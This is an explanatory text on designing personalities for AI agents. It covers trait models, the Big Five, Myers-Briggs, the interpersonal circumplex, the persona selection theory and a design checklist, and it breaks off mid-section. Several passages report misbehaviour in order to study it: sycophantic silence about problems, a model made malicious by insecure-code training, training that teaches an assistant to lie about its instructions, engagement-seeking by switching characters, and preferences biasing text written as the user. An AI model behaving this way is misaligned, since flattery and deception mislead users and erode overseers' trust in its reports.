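# Personality Engineering for AI Agents: Designing Traits for Work with People

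## What personality engineering means

Personality engineering is the deliberate design of how an AI agent tends to behave towards the people it works with. Designers describe the behaviour they want in terms borrowed from the psychology of personality, build it into the agent and test whether it appears. Suppose two equally skilled agents are each organising a workshop, and both notice that the user has planned lunch for 80 people in a room that holds 50. One immediately tells the user that the room is too small and waits for a decision before booking anything. The other books the speakers' travel, then mentions the room in its summary at the end of the day. Both agents report the problem, but they differ in when and how they do so, which is what designers try to control through personality engineering.

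Here, an agent is an AI system that takes actions in a task as well as answering questions. Most agents run on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. A trait is a dimension on which people or agents differ in how they usually behave. One early warning about a problem with a room is weak evidence of a trait, because the agent may only have checked the room first. If it also speaks up early about a doubtful budget and a clash of dates, with different users, it is reasonable to rate it high on a trait such as assertiveness. Soto and John (2017), in *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*, define assertiveness as willingness to express one's opinions and goals in social situations. An agent's personality is the whole pattern of behaviour that stays recognisable across tasks and conversations. Its trait profile is the set of trait levels that a designer has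 chosen, such as high assertiveness with moderate sociability.

Describing an agent's personality does not imply that it has feelings or an inner life. Saucier and Goldberg (2001) argue in *Lexical Studies of Indigenous Personality Factors* that words for personality describe what an observer can see and leave the causes open, even for people, so they offer "a framework for description, but not necessarily for explanation". The word "warm", for example, describes an agent's messages. Saucier and Goldberg add that their approach does not assume in advance that the attributes are stable. Designers of agents should not assume this either, and have to show by testing that a pattern lasts.

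### Where trait models come from

Trait models began with dictionary searches for words that describe character, such as the one the British scientist Francis Galton made in 1884. His search relied on what psychologists now call the lexical hypothesis, which holds that the differences between people that matter most in their dealings with one another end up as single words. *The Structure of Phenotypic Personality Traits* (Goldberg, 1993) traces this work from Galton to the American psychologists Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert. Their 1936 compendium contained about 4,500 trait words, too many to use as separate scales for rating a person or specifying an agent.

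Psychologists shortened the list with factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few dimensions behind many correlated measurements. L. L. Thurstone, a pioneer of the method, reported an early result in 1934. He gave 60 common adjectives to 1,300 people and asked each of them to think of someone they knew well and underline every adjective they might use to describe that person. Some adjectives go together. A rater who underlines "organised" will probably underline "thorough" too. Sixty adjectives make 1,770 pairs, each with its own correlation, and factor analysis tries to reproduce all of them from a simple model:

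rating on an adjective = (weight 1 × factor 1) + (weight 2 × factor 2) + … + a remainder peculiar to that adjective

In the simplest version of factor analysis, where the factors are independent, two adjectives correlate to the extent that both carry weight on the same factors. Thurstone found that five factors were enough to account for the correlations. A psychologist names each factor by looking at the adjectives with the heaviest weights, which is one reason the labels still vary.

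Thurstone's adjectives were too haphazardly chosen to produce today's five factors, which emerged from a long argument over Raymond Cattell's work. Cattell reduced the 4,500 words to 35 variables and reported at least a dozen factors. Other researchers who analysed those variables, among them Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal in studies for the US Air Force, could replicate only five. John Digman of the University of Hawaii believed for years that there were ten or more. In 1978, while preparing old data sets for a class, Digman found clerical errors in two of Cattell's studies. Digman also found that five-factor solutions agreed across studies but solutions with more factors did not. Goldberg, also once a critic of the model, describes this history as a series of failed attempts to replace it.

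Factor analysis of standard personality questionnaires led separately to the same five factors. Researchers first found three main dimensions and later added two, according to the systematic review *Self‐Report Questionnaires to Measure Big Five Personality Traits in Children and Adolescents*. In *Validation of the five-factor model of personality across instruments and observers*, McCrae and Costa (1987) used both adjectives and questionnaires, and identified the five factors in 738 peer ratings of 275 adults. The average peer rating correlated with the person's self-description at between .25 and .62, depending on the comparison, so peers and self-descriptions broadly agreed, though far from perfectly.

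The five-factor model has limits that also apply to agents. Saucier and Goldberg reviewed studies in 13 languages and found that the five factors appear more clearly in some languages, notably English and German, than in others. The factors also summarise differences among people, and nothing in their history shows that AI agents differ from one another in the same five ways. Designers can still use the model's trait words in a specification, because the words come from everyday speech and designers and users only need to understand them in roughly the same way.

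### The Big Five and the interpersonal circumplex

Psychologists call the resulting model the Big Five, or OCEAN after the initials of its dimensions. Soto and John divide each dimension into three narrower traits, called facets, and measure them with 60 short statements that people rate from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly". The table gives examples of how the workshop agent might express each dimension in its behavior.

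| Dimension | Facets | An agent at a high level | An agent at a low level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Intellectual curiosity, aesthetic sensitivity, creative imagination | Suggests two sittings, or lunch outdoors | Lists larger rooms in the same building |
| Conscientiousness | Organisation, productiveness, responsibility | Checks each booking against the guest list and reports what is still open | Makes the bookings and leaves loose ends unlisted |
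| Extraversion | Sociability, assertiveness, energy level | Raises the room problem unasked and recommends a fix | Answers briefly and waits for questions |
| Agreeableness | Compassion, respectfulness, trust | Acknowledges the work in the plan and accepts the user's headcount | Calls the plan unworkable and asks for proof of the headcount |
| Neuroticism | Anxiety, depression, emotional volatility | Repeats the warning in every message and changes tone after criticism | States the problem once and keeps an even tone |

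The facets matter because each of the five broad dimensions combines traits that a designer may want to set separately. Someone who wants early warnings without small talk should specify high assertiveness and low sociability, because "high extraversion" would call for high levels of both. As Soto and John describe the tradeoff, broad traits summarise more behaviour but describe it less precisely. They also renamed two dimensions because readers misunderstood them. Neuroticism became "negative emotionality", since "neurotic" sounds like a diagnosis, and openness became "open-mindedness", since people without training in psychology often took it to mean sociability. A written specification for an agent can be misread in the same ways.

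The interpersonal circumplex is a smaller model that covers only behaviour towards others. It has two axes. Warmth runs from cold and distant to friendly and close, and dominance runs from giving up control to taking it. Many everyday descriptions combine the two. *Using Interpersonal Dimensions of Personality and Personality Pathology*, a study of psychotherapy sessions, classes critical behaviour as cold and dominant, and cooperative behaviour as warm and submissive. The agent that stops the workshop bookings to warn its user is the more dominant of the two, and it can be dominant in a warm or a cold way. The circumplex overlaps with the Big Five. *PsychAdapter*, a method for making language models write with chosen traits, treats the circumplex's axes as extraversion and agreeableness rotated by 22.5 degrees (Vu, Nguyen, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026).

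### Computers as social actors

Designing an agent's manner makes sense only if people respond to it. For three decades, the standard evidence that they do was a set of experiments by Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University, known by the slogan "computers are social actors". In his seminar talk *Computers Are Social Actors*, Nass (1992) reported that even people who knew computers well applied social rules when judging one, such as giving more weight to praise from others than to self-praise.

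The best-known experiment, published in 1994, tested politeness. A computer taught students 20 facts about American culture, tested them, told each of them that they had answered the same 8 of 12 questions correctly, and praised its own teaching. The students then rated the computer's performance, some on the same machine and some on an identical machine in another room. With ten students in each group, the average score was 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other, much as people rate a teacher more kindly when the teacher is asking. Nass and colleagues later tested whether people would treat a computer as a teammate. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) recounts that, across the research programme, users favoured a computer on their own team and returned its politeness, even while denying that computers deserved social treatment.

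These findings are now of historical interest. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the politeness experiment with 132 participants, following the original scripts, and found no difference between the groups, which both gave an average of 5.7. Heyselaar argues that the effect depends on novelty, and that students in the early 1990s had hardly met a computer that behaved socially. Heyselaar also acknowledges that people today may assume all computers share data, and so may have been polite in both rooms. Both averages are close to the higher of the two original scores, so the results do not rule this out.

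One failed replication on desktop computers does not settle how people treat a system that converses. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) still predicts the effect with chatbots because they are new and give richer social cues than a desktop computer, but this has yet to be shown. The newer evidence is mixed. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) cites findings that people's politeness towards AI falls over the course of an interaction, faster than it does between humans, but also that people judge polite systems more trustworthy. The original experiments mostly involved a single session with a computer that followed fixed rules, so only studies of present-day agents can show whether a given trait helps someone who works with an agent for months.

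### Three uses of one phrase

The phrase "personality engineering" goes back at least to 1995, when L. S. Endres used it in the title of a paper on applying human personality theory to artificial personalities. It now has three uses. In *Personality Engineering* (Sieu, 2026), an article from the software company Amdocs, it is a corporate design practice that keeps a company's agents consistent with its brand. In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026), it is a research method that gives AI negotiators set levels of warmth and dominance to test theories of negotiation. In *Experiences Build Characters* (Wang, Zhuang and Liu, 2026), it means shaping training data so that a model learns the desired traits from it.

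### What personality leaves out

Capability is what an agent can do. An agent that never notices the 50-seat limit lacks a capability, and changing its manner will not supply it. OpenAI makes the same distinction in its commercial chatbot, ChatGPT. It tells users that choosing a different personality does not change what the system can do. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* also lets them set warmth to "more", "default" or "less" without changing the chatbot's capabilities.

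An agent's personality and competence are hard to separate completely. *Five-Factor Personality Inventories Have a Competence-Related Higher-Order Factor Due to Item Phrasing* points out that some trait words, especially conscientiousness, include a judgement of competence. Being thorough partly means doing the work well, whereas visiting friends takes no particular skill. An agent told to be conscientious may therefore sound careful without checking anything. Methods that alter the model itself can also change both personality and competence. Wang and colleagues saw trait scores and test accuracy shift together when they trained a model further on specialised text. A designer who changes an agent's personality should measure its skill again afterwards.

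Values and safety rules determine what an agent must or must not do, whatever its manner. An agent that finds the problem with the room but keeps quiet because the user seems pleased with the plan is showing sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy. Sycophancy is different from high agreeableness, since an agreeable agent can deliver bad news kindly. The rules also limit how far a trait may go. An unassertive agent may wait until the end of the day to mention the room while the booking is free to cancel, but it must speak up before paying a deposit that the user cannot get back.

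A fictional persona is different from a personality. A designer might call the workshop agent Maya and make her a former event planner from Leeds who loves jazz. This biography helps users picture a character, but it doesn't specify whether Maya warns them early or late. An agent can have a precise trait profile without even a name. The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Vaccaro and Curhan, for example, use "persona" to mean a setting of warmth and dominance, with no life story. A personality also doesn't have to affect everything an agent produces. OpenAI notes that when a user asks for an email draft or code, ChatGPT fits the style to the instructions and context, and not necessarily to the chosen personality.

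### The order of the work

A team first decides whether to design a personality at all, since an agent will have some recognisable manner even if nobody plans it. It then chooses a trait model, which supplies the dimensions, and sets a level on each to suit the task. The levels are meant to produce warranted trust, meaning that people rely on the agent as much as its reliability justifies and no more. Next the team builds the profile into the agent, through instructions or training, and tests whether the behaviour changed as intended. It repeats those tests whenever the underlying model changes. Once the profile is stable, the team can try matching different profiles to different users. The team lets the profile adapt during the work only as a last step, because without a stable starting point nobody can tell adaptation from drift.

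## Deciding whether to design a personality

### The manner an agent already has

The commercial case for personality engineering starts from the fact that the workshop agent will report the overfull room at some moment and in some tone, whether or not anyone chose them. An agent's manner comes from the model a company picks, the prompts its engineers write, the data behind the agent and the unusual cases its testers did or did not foresee. Technical staff make most of these choices, usually while thinking about whether the agent can finish the task. Sieu therefore argues that leaving the personality alone is also a design decision, and that it tends to produce capable agents that customers forget.

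Sieu's remedy has four stages. During Discover, a company audits its agents for inconsistent behaviour and gets its departments to agree on how the agents should come across. During Define, it writes down what they agreed as principles. During Develop, it produces material engineers can use, such as prompts and rules for passing a customer from one agent to another. During Deliver, it sets targets for consistent behaviour alongside those for completed tasks, and makes revisions after launch. Sieu thinks most companies invest too little in this last stage.

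The consultancy Deloitte makes much the same case under the name "botsonality". Deloitte's *Your AI has a personality, whether you consciously design it or not* divides personality design into three layers. The core identity covers values and fixed behaviour, such as how the agent responds to rudeness and whether it asks questions before trying to solve a problem, which is close to the difference between the two workshop agents. The expression layer covers tone and formatting, including whether the agent says "Hi!" or "Hello." The adaptive layer lets the agent adjust to the channel, the user's history and the urgency of the request.

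Both firms sell personality design, and the customer statistics they cite do little to support the case for it. Sieu cites a survey in which half of chatbot users reported frustration with robotic, off-brand experiences, and an Amdocs study in which 53% of customers said they would leave a brand after one bad experience. Neither figure compares a designed personality with an undesigned one, and a bad experience may be a wrong answer. Deloitte cites a study of over 57,000 chatbot interactions as evidence that designed personalities outperform unguided systems. By Deloitte's own description, though, the study tested whether matching the chatbot's personality to the customer's raised sales, not whether designed personalities outperform unguided systems.

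Without the numbers, the argument is sound but modest. A company should know what manner its agents have, and may then decide to keep it. Developers already train commercial models deliberately to have a certain manner, and that default is good enough for many tasks. Deloitte's cautionary example is a parcel firm whose chatbot began swearing at customers and criticising the company after a system update. This is a better argument for testing after updates than for giving the chatbot a character.

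### What a written specification adds

A stronger reason to design is that people can review and test a written specification. "Make it friendly" is too vague for that. One engineer will add small talk, another will soften bad news, and a third will have the agent praise the user's plan. A more specific instruction would be "Tell the user about any problem that affects a booking before making another booking, and propose one fix." A manager can object to that sentence before anyone builds the agent. Testers can give the agent 100 workshop plans, each with a planted fault, and count how often it warns the user in time.

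This instruction is a behaviour rule, however, and contains no psychology. A trait model could cover situations that a list of such rules leaves out. The rule deals with faults that affect a booking, but not with a keynote speaker whose emails start to sound reluctant. A specification of high assertiveness is meant to cover both. It is also vaguer than the rule, so it is worth including only if a language model extends a trait word to new situations roughly as a person would.

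### The persona selection model

There is some reason to think language models do this. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out a theory of how an AI assistant gets its character. They work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and they credit the basic idea to earlier writers.

The theory follows the two phases of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of documents. To continue a novel or a forum argument well, it has to represent the people in it, including their aims and temperaments. Marks and colleagues call these simulated characters personas. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on conversations between a user and an "Assistant", reinforcing good replies. According to the theory, this mostly selects and refines one of the many characters the model can already simulate.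 Users then deal with that character, and its traits largely explain how it behaves.

This gives a way to predict the effect of a training example: ask what sort of character would give that reply, and expect the Assistant to become more like it. In its strictest form the idea resembles Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

new weight of a character ∝ old weight × probability that this character would give the reply

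Suppose a model gives equal weight to two characters. One is candid and would warn about the room 80% of the time, and the other avoids bad news and would warn 20% of the time. After one training example with a timely warning, the candid character has 80% of the weight. After a second, it has about 94%. Marks and colleagues think this strict version is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports, but it shows why training on warnings about rooms might also make an agent more candid about budgets.

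Their best evidence comes from training that has unexpected effects. Researchers trained a model only to write insecure code, and it also began to express a wish to harm people. This broader change did not appear when they used the same code but changed the prompts to ask for insecure code. The theory explains both results, since writing insecure code unasked suggests a malicious character and writing it on request suggests an obliging one. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, without any examples of it doing so. The model then wrote in German when told to respond as Pangolin.

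Other evidence comes from models' everyday behaviour and internal activity. When explaining why humans crave sugar, Claude wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Developers have no obvious reason to reward such claims, but they are to be expected if the Assistant draws on human characters. Researchers have also found patterns of internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. Strengthening one of these patterns produces the corresponding behaviour, and both instructions and further training can shift the patterns.

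The theory does not easily explain mistakes that no human character would make. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and then that it was correct. Marks and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the limited skill of the underlying model, much as a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water will write a chemist who gets it wrong. That is plausible, but a theory is hard to refute if its failures can be attributed to the model's lack of skill. They also concede that the internal evidence may be skewed, because patterns left over from pre-training may be the easiest to find.

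It remains an open question whether anything besides the character steers the model. In one test, the Assistant's preferences affected text that the model was writing as the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a task the model tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid. It wrote "heads", which led to the preferred task, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across variants of the test, the same model before post-training was usually close to even.

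The theory gives designers reason to expect that trait words will also shape an agent's behaviour in cases they didn't list, but that training one trait may bring unintended ones. Marks and colleagues give the example of an assistant with confidential instructions. Training it to say that it has no such instructions may favour a character that is more willing to lie in general, whereas training it to say that it can't reveal them avoids the problem. Similarly, a workshop agent trained never to sound worried might also become slower to mention problems. The theory does not show that human trait models are the right vocabulary for these characters, and it does not replace testing.

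### Tool or teammate

Many critics of designed personalities object to treating software as a colleague. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces the dispute to J. C. R. Licklider, who in 1960 imagined the computer as a partner in decisions, and Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 described it as a means of extending human intellect under human control. Business opinion is now closer to Licklider's view. In a survey cited by Fortune (2026), 76% of executives said they saw AI agents more as coworkers than as tools.

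Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has argued the other side for years. In a book extract published as *Hitting the Books*, he describes what he calls "Nass's fallacy". Designers concluded from Clifford Nass's experiments that computers ought to be social, without checking whether some other design would work better. One team building a rescue robot had it send its operators text messages describing what it was "seeing", although a photograph would have given them more information faster. By the same reasoning, the workshop agent should show a floor plan with 30 guests who have no seat instead of writing a tactful paragraph. Shneiderman's other main objection is that a computer cannot be liable for anything, so making it look like a colleague obscures who is responsible.

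Chirag Shah, who studies how people search for information, also rejects the language of collaboration but thinks that "just a tool" understates the stakes. *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI* (Shneiderman, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which Shah points out that a hammer does not change what its users believe they know or weaken their motivation to learn. He argues that AI systems do both because companies deploy them as if they had agency.

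Shneiderman's own alternative involves a good deal of personality design. He proposes a control panel beside the chat window where users choose goals, styles, tones and formats, since few of them know about the 25 styles he counts in ChatGPT. In *On AI Anthropomorphism*, his exchange with Michael Muller, the suggested replacement for a chatbot's apologetic refusal is a statement, without the word "I", that OpenAI designed GPT-4 not to answer such requests. Someone has to write that statement, build it in and check that the system keeps to it. A deliberately plain manner is also a design choice, and in trait terms it might combine low sociability with high conscientiousness and an even tone.

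Nolan defends the opposite preference in *Embracing A World Of Many AI Personalities*, arguing that people will attribute human qualities to AI anyway, and that describing a model's personality helps people without technical training judge whether a reply is honest or sycophantic. Nolan wants agents that act as peers and challenge their teammates. But an agent can do that without being called a teammate, and the best evidence of harm concerns the use of that label.

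Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, gave finance and human resources managers 20 minutes to review five documents with built-in errors. Some managers read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool. Others read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee on their department's organisational chart, or from Alex, a human employee. The documents were identical. Across all 813 managers in the analysis, the label made no statistically significant difference to any main outcome.

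The effects appeared among managers whose companies already list AI agents on organisational charts, as 23% of managers in the initial survey reported. These managers' review accuracy score was 0.44 under the tool label and about 0.07 lower under the AI employee label. The score combines how many errors a manager caught with how many of their flags were right. Half of the managers asked for a further review under the tool label, and that share was 22 percentage points higher under the AI employee label, even though needless requests cost them money. Under the AI employee label, they also assigned 9 points less of the responsibility to themselves and 8 points more to the AI. The human employee label produced no comparable drop in accuracy.

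Two accounts of the study omit this restriction. *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* (O'Donnell, 2026) reports that people caught 18% fewer errors when the work came from an "AI employee". A summary of *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure for managers in general, along with shifts in responsibility of 9 and 8 points that match the subgroup's. If the 23% share was the same in the experiment, the subgroup had fewer than 200 managers across three labels, so its estimates are rough.

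Wiles and colleagues changed only the agent's name and job title, not its behaviour, so their results count against fictional personas and places on the organisational chart but not against trait profiles. Such labels also seem to bring little benefit, since Kropp, Bedard and Wiles report that they do not meaningfully increase people's intention to adopt AI. *What's in a Name?* (2026) reports that employees who already saw their AI as a teammate accepted it more readily, but that presenting AI as a teammate lowered some measures of acceptance after controlling for how much of a mind people saw in it. A company that wants its staff to regard an agent as a teammate may do better to let them reach that view themselves.

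### Attachment and misplaced trust

A human-like manner can also lead people to believe that an agent is conscious. In *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming*, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI (2025) warns about systems that seem conscious but are not. He lists eight ingredients of such systems, including fluent language, an empathetic personality, long memory, claims of experience and the freedom to act alone. He considers most of them useful separately, but fears that in combination they will persuade many people to campaign for the rights of software. He notes that some users have already fallen in love with a chatbot or taken it for a god.

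Suleyman still wants AI to have a personality. He wants to build a supportive companion with "personality without personhood", which would present itself only as an AI and never claim feelings such as guilt or jealousy. It might even break the illusion occasionally to remind users of its limits. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) found that, on average, people's reactions depended more on whether an AI seemed sentient than on whether it seemed autonomous. This offers some support for addressing claims about feelings first.

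Suleyman also holds that seemingly conscious AI will arise only if someone engineers it. Under the persona selection model, however, some of its features may appear without being engineered. Marks and colleagues report that assistants voice frustration and describe themselves as human, although, as far as they know, nothing in Claude's training directly rewards this. If so, an agent whose personality nobody designed will show some of the cues that Suleyman wants to remove, which makes his objection an argument for design. Designers need to remove these cues carefully, since Marks and colleagues warn that training an assistant to deny having emotions may teach it to conceal things.

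How much attachment matters depends on the agent's job. In *Feeling Vulnerable With My AI Companion*, Abboud, Pitardi and Marriott (2026) studied people who turn to AI for emotional and social needs. They analysed 1,131 online posts and surveyed 610 people, and concluded that relationships with AI can support or harm well-being. Someone who uses an agent to book rooms is less exposed to these effects, though months of daily work with an attentive agent could increase their exposure.

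Trust is the more immediate problem at work, because a good manner can hide bad results. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on decision support and describes a "fluency trap", in which smooth presentation raises trust without improving decisions. Hollow warmth can also backfire. Sieu cites researchers at Brown University on "deceptive empathy", where a system tells users that it understands how hard things are but does nothing about the problem. Users found this jarring.

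A plain manner does not remove this risk, because a message like "Room booked, all confirmed" can hide an unchecked guest list as easily as a friendly paragraph can. It helps to require the agent to list what it checked, where the figure of 50 seats came from and what remains unconfirmed. Testers should also grade the work with the agent's messages removed, so that a pleasant tone cannot raise the grade.

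### When the goal is engagement

Some companies design personalities to keep people coming back. Deloitte promises that a good botsonality will "deepen engagement and loyalty", and praises the sarcastic daily reminders of the language-learning app Duolingo. Return visits may help someone learning Spanish, but the user of a workshop agent wants the event organised in as few messages as possible, so extra visits waste their time.

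User ratings are an unreliable guard against sycophancy. A 2026 study in *Science* by Myra Cheng and colleagues, summarised by Shneiderman, found that people rated sycophantic replies as higher in quality and placed more trust in the models that gave them. The replies also made people more certain they were right and less willing to apologise. A team that adjusts an agent to maximise its ratings may therefore be training it to flatter. Deloitte acknowledges this danger, citing an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that relied too heavily on short-term feedback. It also warns that an overly familiar agent encourages people to share too much.

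A speculative case described by Marks and colleagues shows why a written profile cannot make up for a bad training target. A model trained to maximise engagement might learn to switch between characters until one holds the user's attention. Each character might match its written profile, and none would have the goal of keeping the user talking, but the system as a whole would still pursue engagement. The usual defence of design, that a written profile exposes the goal so a reviewer can remove it, would then fail. An essay published by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) proposes outside limits instead, including a duty for agents to tell users whenever they speak on behalf of a sponsor.

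This objection has the weakest reply, because a team cannot write a specification that overrides what its company pays it to achieve. The team can still leave out the name and any claims to have feelings, and it can test the work separately.

### Servant, partner or competitor

*How giving AI a personality changes the way consumers buy* (Dolan, 2026) describes four experiments on which role people want an AI product to play. Crystal Lee of Shantou University and Yung-Cheng Shen of National Taiwan Normal University published the experiments in *Psychology & Marketing* in 2026. Lee and Shen started from the idea that people like to stay in charge of their tools. A servant role signals submission, a partner role signals equality, and a competitor role signals a challenge.

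In the first experiment, 634 people saw a fitness robot presented in one of the three roles in a simulated online shop. The competitor seemed most threatening, which lowered people's sense of dominance and, in turn, their intention to buy. The servant did best, and the partner did almost as well. In the second experiment, with 637 people and a programming robot, the competitor seemed less threatening with rounded shapes than with sharp angles, but shape made little difference for the servant.

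The third experiment is the most useful for anyone writing a trait profile. Lee and Shen varied the product's humour for 643 participants. Teasing and sarcasm made the servant much less appealing but hardly affected the partner, because people took the same jokes from the partner as banter between equals. A trait level that suits one role can therefore make another less appealing. In the fourth experiment, highly motivated people sought out AI that challenged them, which was an exception to the general pattern.

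Findings from other studies on servant and partner roles are mixed. In *The Dual-Path Influence Mechanism of AI Interaction Types on Customer Experience*, Yu, Ke and colleagues used several scenarios and a field experiment, and found that a partner-style AI gave customers a better experience and a greater sense of control than a servant-style one. The finding about control is hard to reconcile with Lee and Shen's account. However, *Falling out with AI-buddies* (2025) reports that a partner relationship has undesirable effects after a service failure, and that companies can reduce them by drawing attention to the AI's ability to learn.

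The roles in Lee and Shen's first experiment differ mainly on the circumplex's dominance axis, and the results suggest that most shoppers prefer to stay in charge. But every participant saw a robot with a role, so the experiment cannot show whether any role is better than none. It also measured what people said they would buy, and an agent that defers to its user may sell well but still leave the room problem until the end of the day.

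### A checklist

A team can choose between three levels of personality design. With a plain default, the agent has no name and writes brief, factual messages without small talk or claims of feeling. Behaviour rules are a short list of instructions for particular situations. A full trait profile covers every dimension of the chosen personality model, with examples. These questions help a team decide between them.

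1. **Has anyone read what the agent writes now?** Collect a few dozen real messages, including some that deliver bad news or answer a complaint. If they are good enough, keep the existing manner and record that as a decision.
2. **How much does the agent communicate?** If it mostly updates records or hands over files, choose the plain default.
3. **Can the team list the situations where manner matters?** If the list fits on a page, write behaviour rules. If new situations keep turning up, a trait profile will cover more of them.
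4. **Do several agents need to behave alike?** A shared trait profile gives separate teams the same target.
5. **Does a person have to check the work?** Leave out the human name and job title whichever option the team chooses, and add a rule that the agent must show what it has and hasn't verified.
6. **Might users confide in the agent or come to depend on it?** Start from the plain default, and add warmth only where there is evidence that it helps them.
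7. **What does the company reward?** If the main target is time spent or return visits, change the target before writing a profile.
8. **Can the team afford to repeat its tests whenever the model changes?** If not, write only as many behaviour rules as it can keep testing.

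## Choosing a psychological model

A team writing a trait profile needs to choose a set of traits. It can take the Big Five, the Myers-Briggs types or the interpersonal circumplex from psychology, or use dimensions that researchers have derived from machines. Four criteria help to compare these options. The dimensions should be continuous, so that a designer can ask for slightly more warmth instead of choosing between "warm" and "cold". The designer should be able to change one dimension without changing the others. Each level of a dimension should produce behaviour that a tester can observe. Finally, the levels should predict how well the task turns out, since a team could control a trait perfectly and find that it has no effect on the result.

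### The Big Five

Each Big Five dimension is a continuous scale, so a personality profile can be written as five numbers. Language models can follow such a profile, at least when they describe themselves. In *Deterministic AI Agent Personality Expression through Standard Psychological Diagnostics*, Kruijssen and Emmons (2025) created ten agents, each with a level from 1 to 5 on every dimension, and gave them a 50-question Big Five test and a Myers-Briggs test. They then averaged 16 measures of how well the answers matched the assigned profiles, where 1 is a perfect match. The average ranged from 0.63 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.79 for o1, a more capable OpenAI model. However, high scores on these tests are weak evidence of how an agent will behave. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports that Big Five self-descriptions from 11 models were reliable but almost unrelated to what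 the models did.

Changing one dimension at a time is harder, partly because the words used to define a trait can also describe other qualities. One prompt in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) describes low openness with a list of adjectives that includes "extremely unintelligent", and low agreeableness with a list that includes "extremely immoral" and "extremely dishonest". A designer who used this wording to lower agreeableness, so that the workshop agent would question a doubtful headcount, would also be asking it to be dishonest. Some of the changes in capability and safety from such prompts may therefore come from the adjectives rather than the trait.

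*Personality Manipulation as a Cognitive Probe in Large Language Models* finds that the internal representations of openness and conscientiousness overlap in two small open models, and develops a technique to separate them. Without this technique, a request for a more imaginative agent might also change how carefully it checks its bookings.

*The Artificial Personality Model* (Dregger, Petz and colleagues, 2026) reports that designers also find the Big Five too abstract to help them decide what an agent should do. The facets help, since "assertive" suggests more specific behaviour than "extraverted". But even with facets, the Big Five has no dimension for honesty or humour, which experts in an earlier study by Dregger considered highly relevant to machines.

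### Myers-Briggs types

The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI) sorts people into 16 types using four either/or choices. Extraverts draw energy from company and introverts from solitude. Sensing types focus on concrete facts and intuitive types on patterns. Thinking types decide by logic and feeling types by how a decision affects people. Judging types like structure, while perceiving types keep their options open. An "ENTP" is extraverted, intuitive, thinking and perceiving.

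Many companies use the test, but it has a poor reputation in psychology. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note heavy criticism of its reliability, validity and rigid categories, and Kruijssen and Emmons call it pseudoscientific. The types also discard a lot of information. Four of the ten agents that Kruijssen and Emmons created have the type ENTP, but their agreeableness ranges from 1 to 3 and their neuroticism from 3 to 5, so a designer who specified only "ENTP" would not know which of these agents to expect.

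Besta, Chandran and colleagues (2025), in *Psychologically Enhanced AI Agents*, used the types anyway, because people commonly use them to judge who suits which task. They gave a model written instructions for each type, without training it further, and tested the resulting agents on stories and strategic games. Each agent wrote stories in response to 100 prompts from an online forum, and a language model scored them. Agents given feeling types wrote more emotional and personal stories, with happier endings, than agents given thinking types or two comparison agents, one with no added personality and one told only to act as an expert. The personality agents' stories were more cohesive and less repetitive than popular human-written ones, but so were the comparison agents' stories, so personality had little to do with that improvement.

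The games produced larger differences. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Besta and colleagues had agents play it repeatedly, exchanging one message before each round and knowing that they didn't have to keep their word. Thinking types defected in about 90% of rounds and feeling types in about 50%. Across several games, thinking types also switched strategies less often, at an average rate of 0.07, compared with 0.16 for feeling types. Introverts did what they had announced about 54% of the time, compared with 33% for extraverts.

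These results show that the instructions changed behaviour, but not that the typology added anything. A feeling type is by definition someone who considers the effect on other people, and a plain instruction to do that might have reduced defection just as much. Neither comparison agent received one. The check that each agent had adopted its type was also lenient, because the test prompts included four examples of answers that fitted the type. Even so, the distinction between sensing and intuition was weak for some types. Besta and colleagues also found that personality made little difference on standard benchmarks of factual recall and reasoning, which leave less room for an agent's manner to affect the result.

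The MBTI has been criticized for its rigid categories. One response is to treat each of its four either/or choices as a scale, so that an agent could be 70% introverted and 30% extraverted. But this gives up the 16 types that make the MBTI popular, and the four scales have less scientific support than the Big Five and include no separate dimension for emotional stability.

### Warmth and dominance as design variables

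Vaccaro and Curhan propose the interpersonal circumplex as the coordinate system for designing AI negotiators. Their article sets out a research programme and reports no new experiment. It begins with negotiation theorists' decades-old advice to be hard on the problem but soft on the people, and to combine concern for oneself with concern for the other side. People tend to treat these aims as a choice between two styles, so researchers have struggled to test what happens when someone pursues both. Vaccaro and Curhan match concern for the other side to warmth and concern for oneself to dominance, the two dimensions of the circumplex, but they do not claim that these dimensions capture everything in the theories.

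They then borrow a procedure from engineering. The researcher chooses the design variables, here an agent's levels of warmth and dominance, and an objective function, which turns the results of a negotiation into a score to maximise. In its simplest form, the function is a weighted sum:

score = (w₁ × value claimed) + (w₂ × value created) + (w₃ × counterpart's satisfaction)

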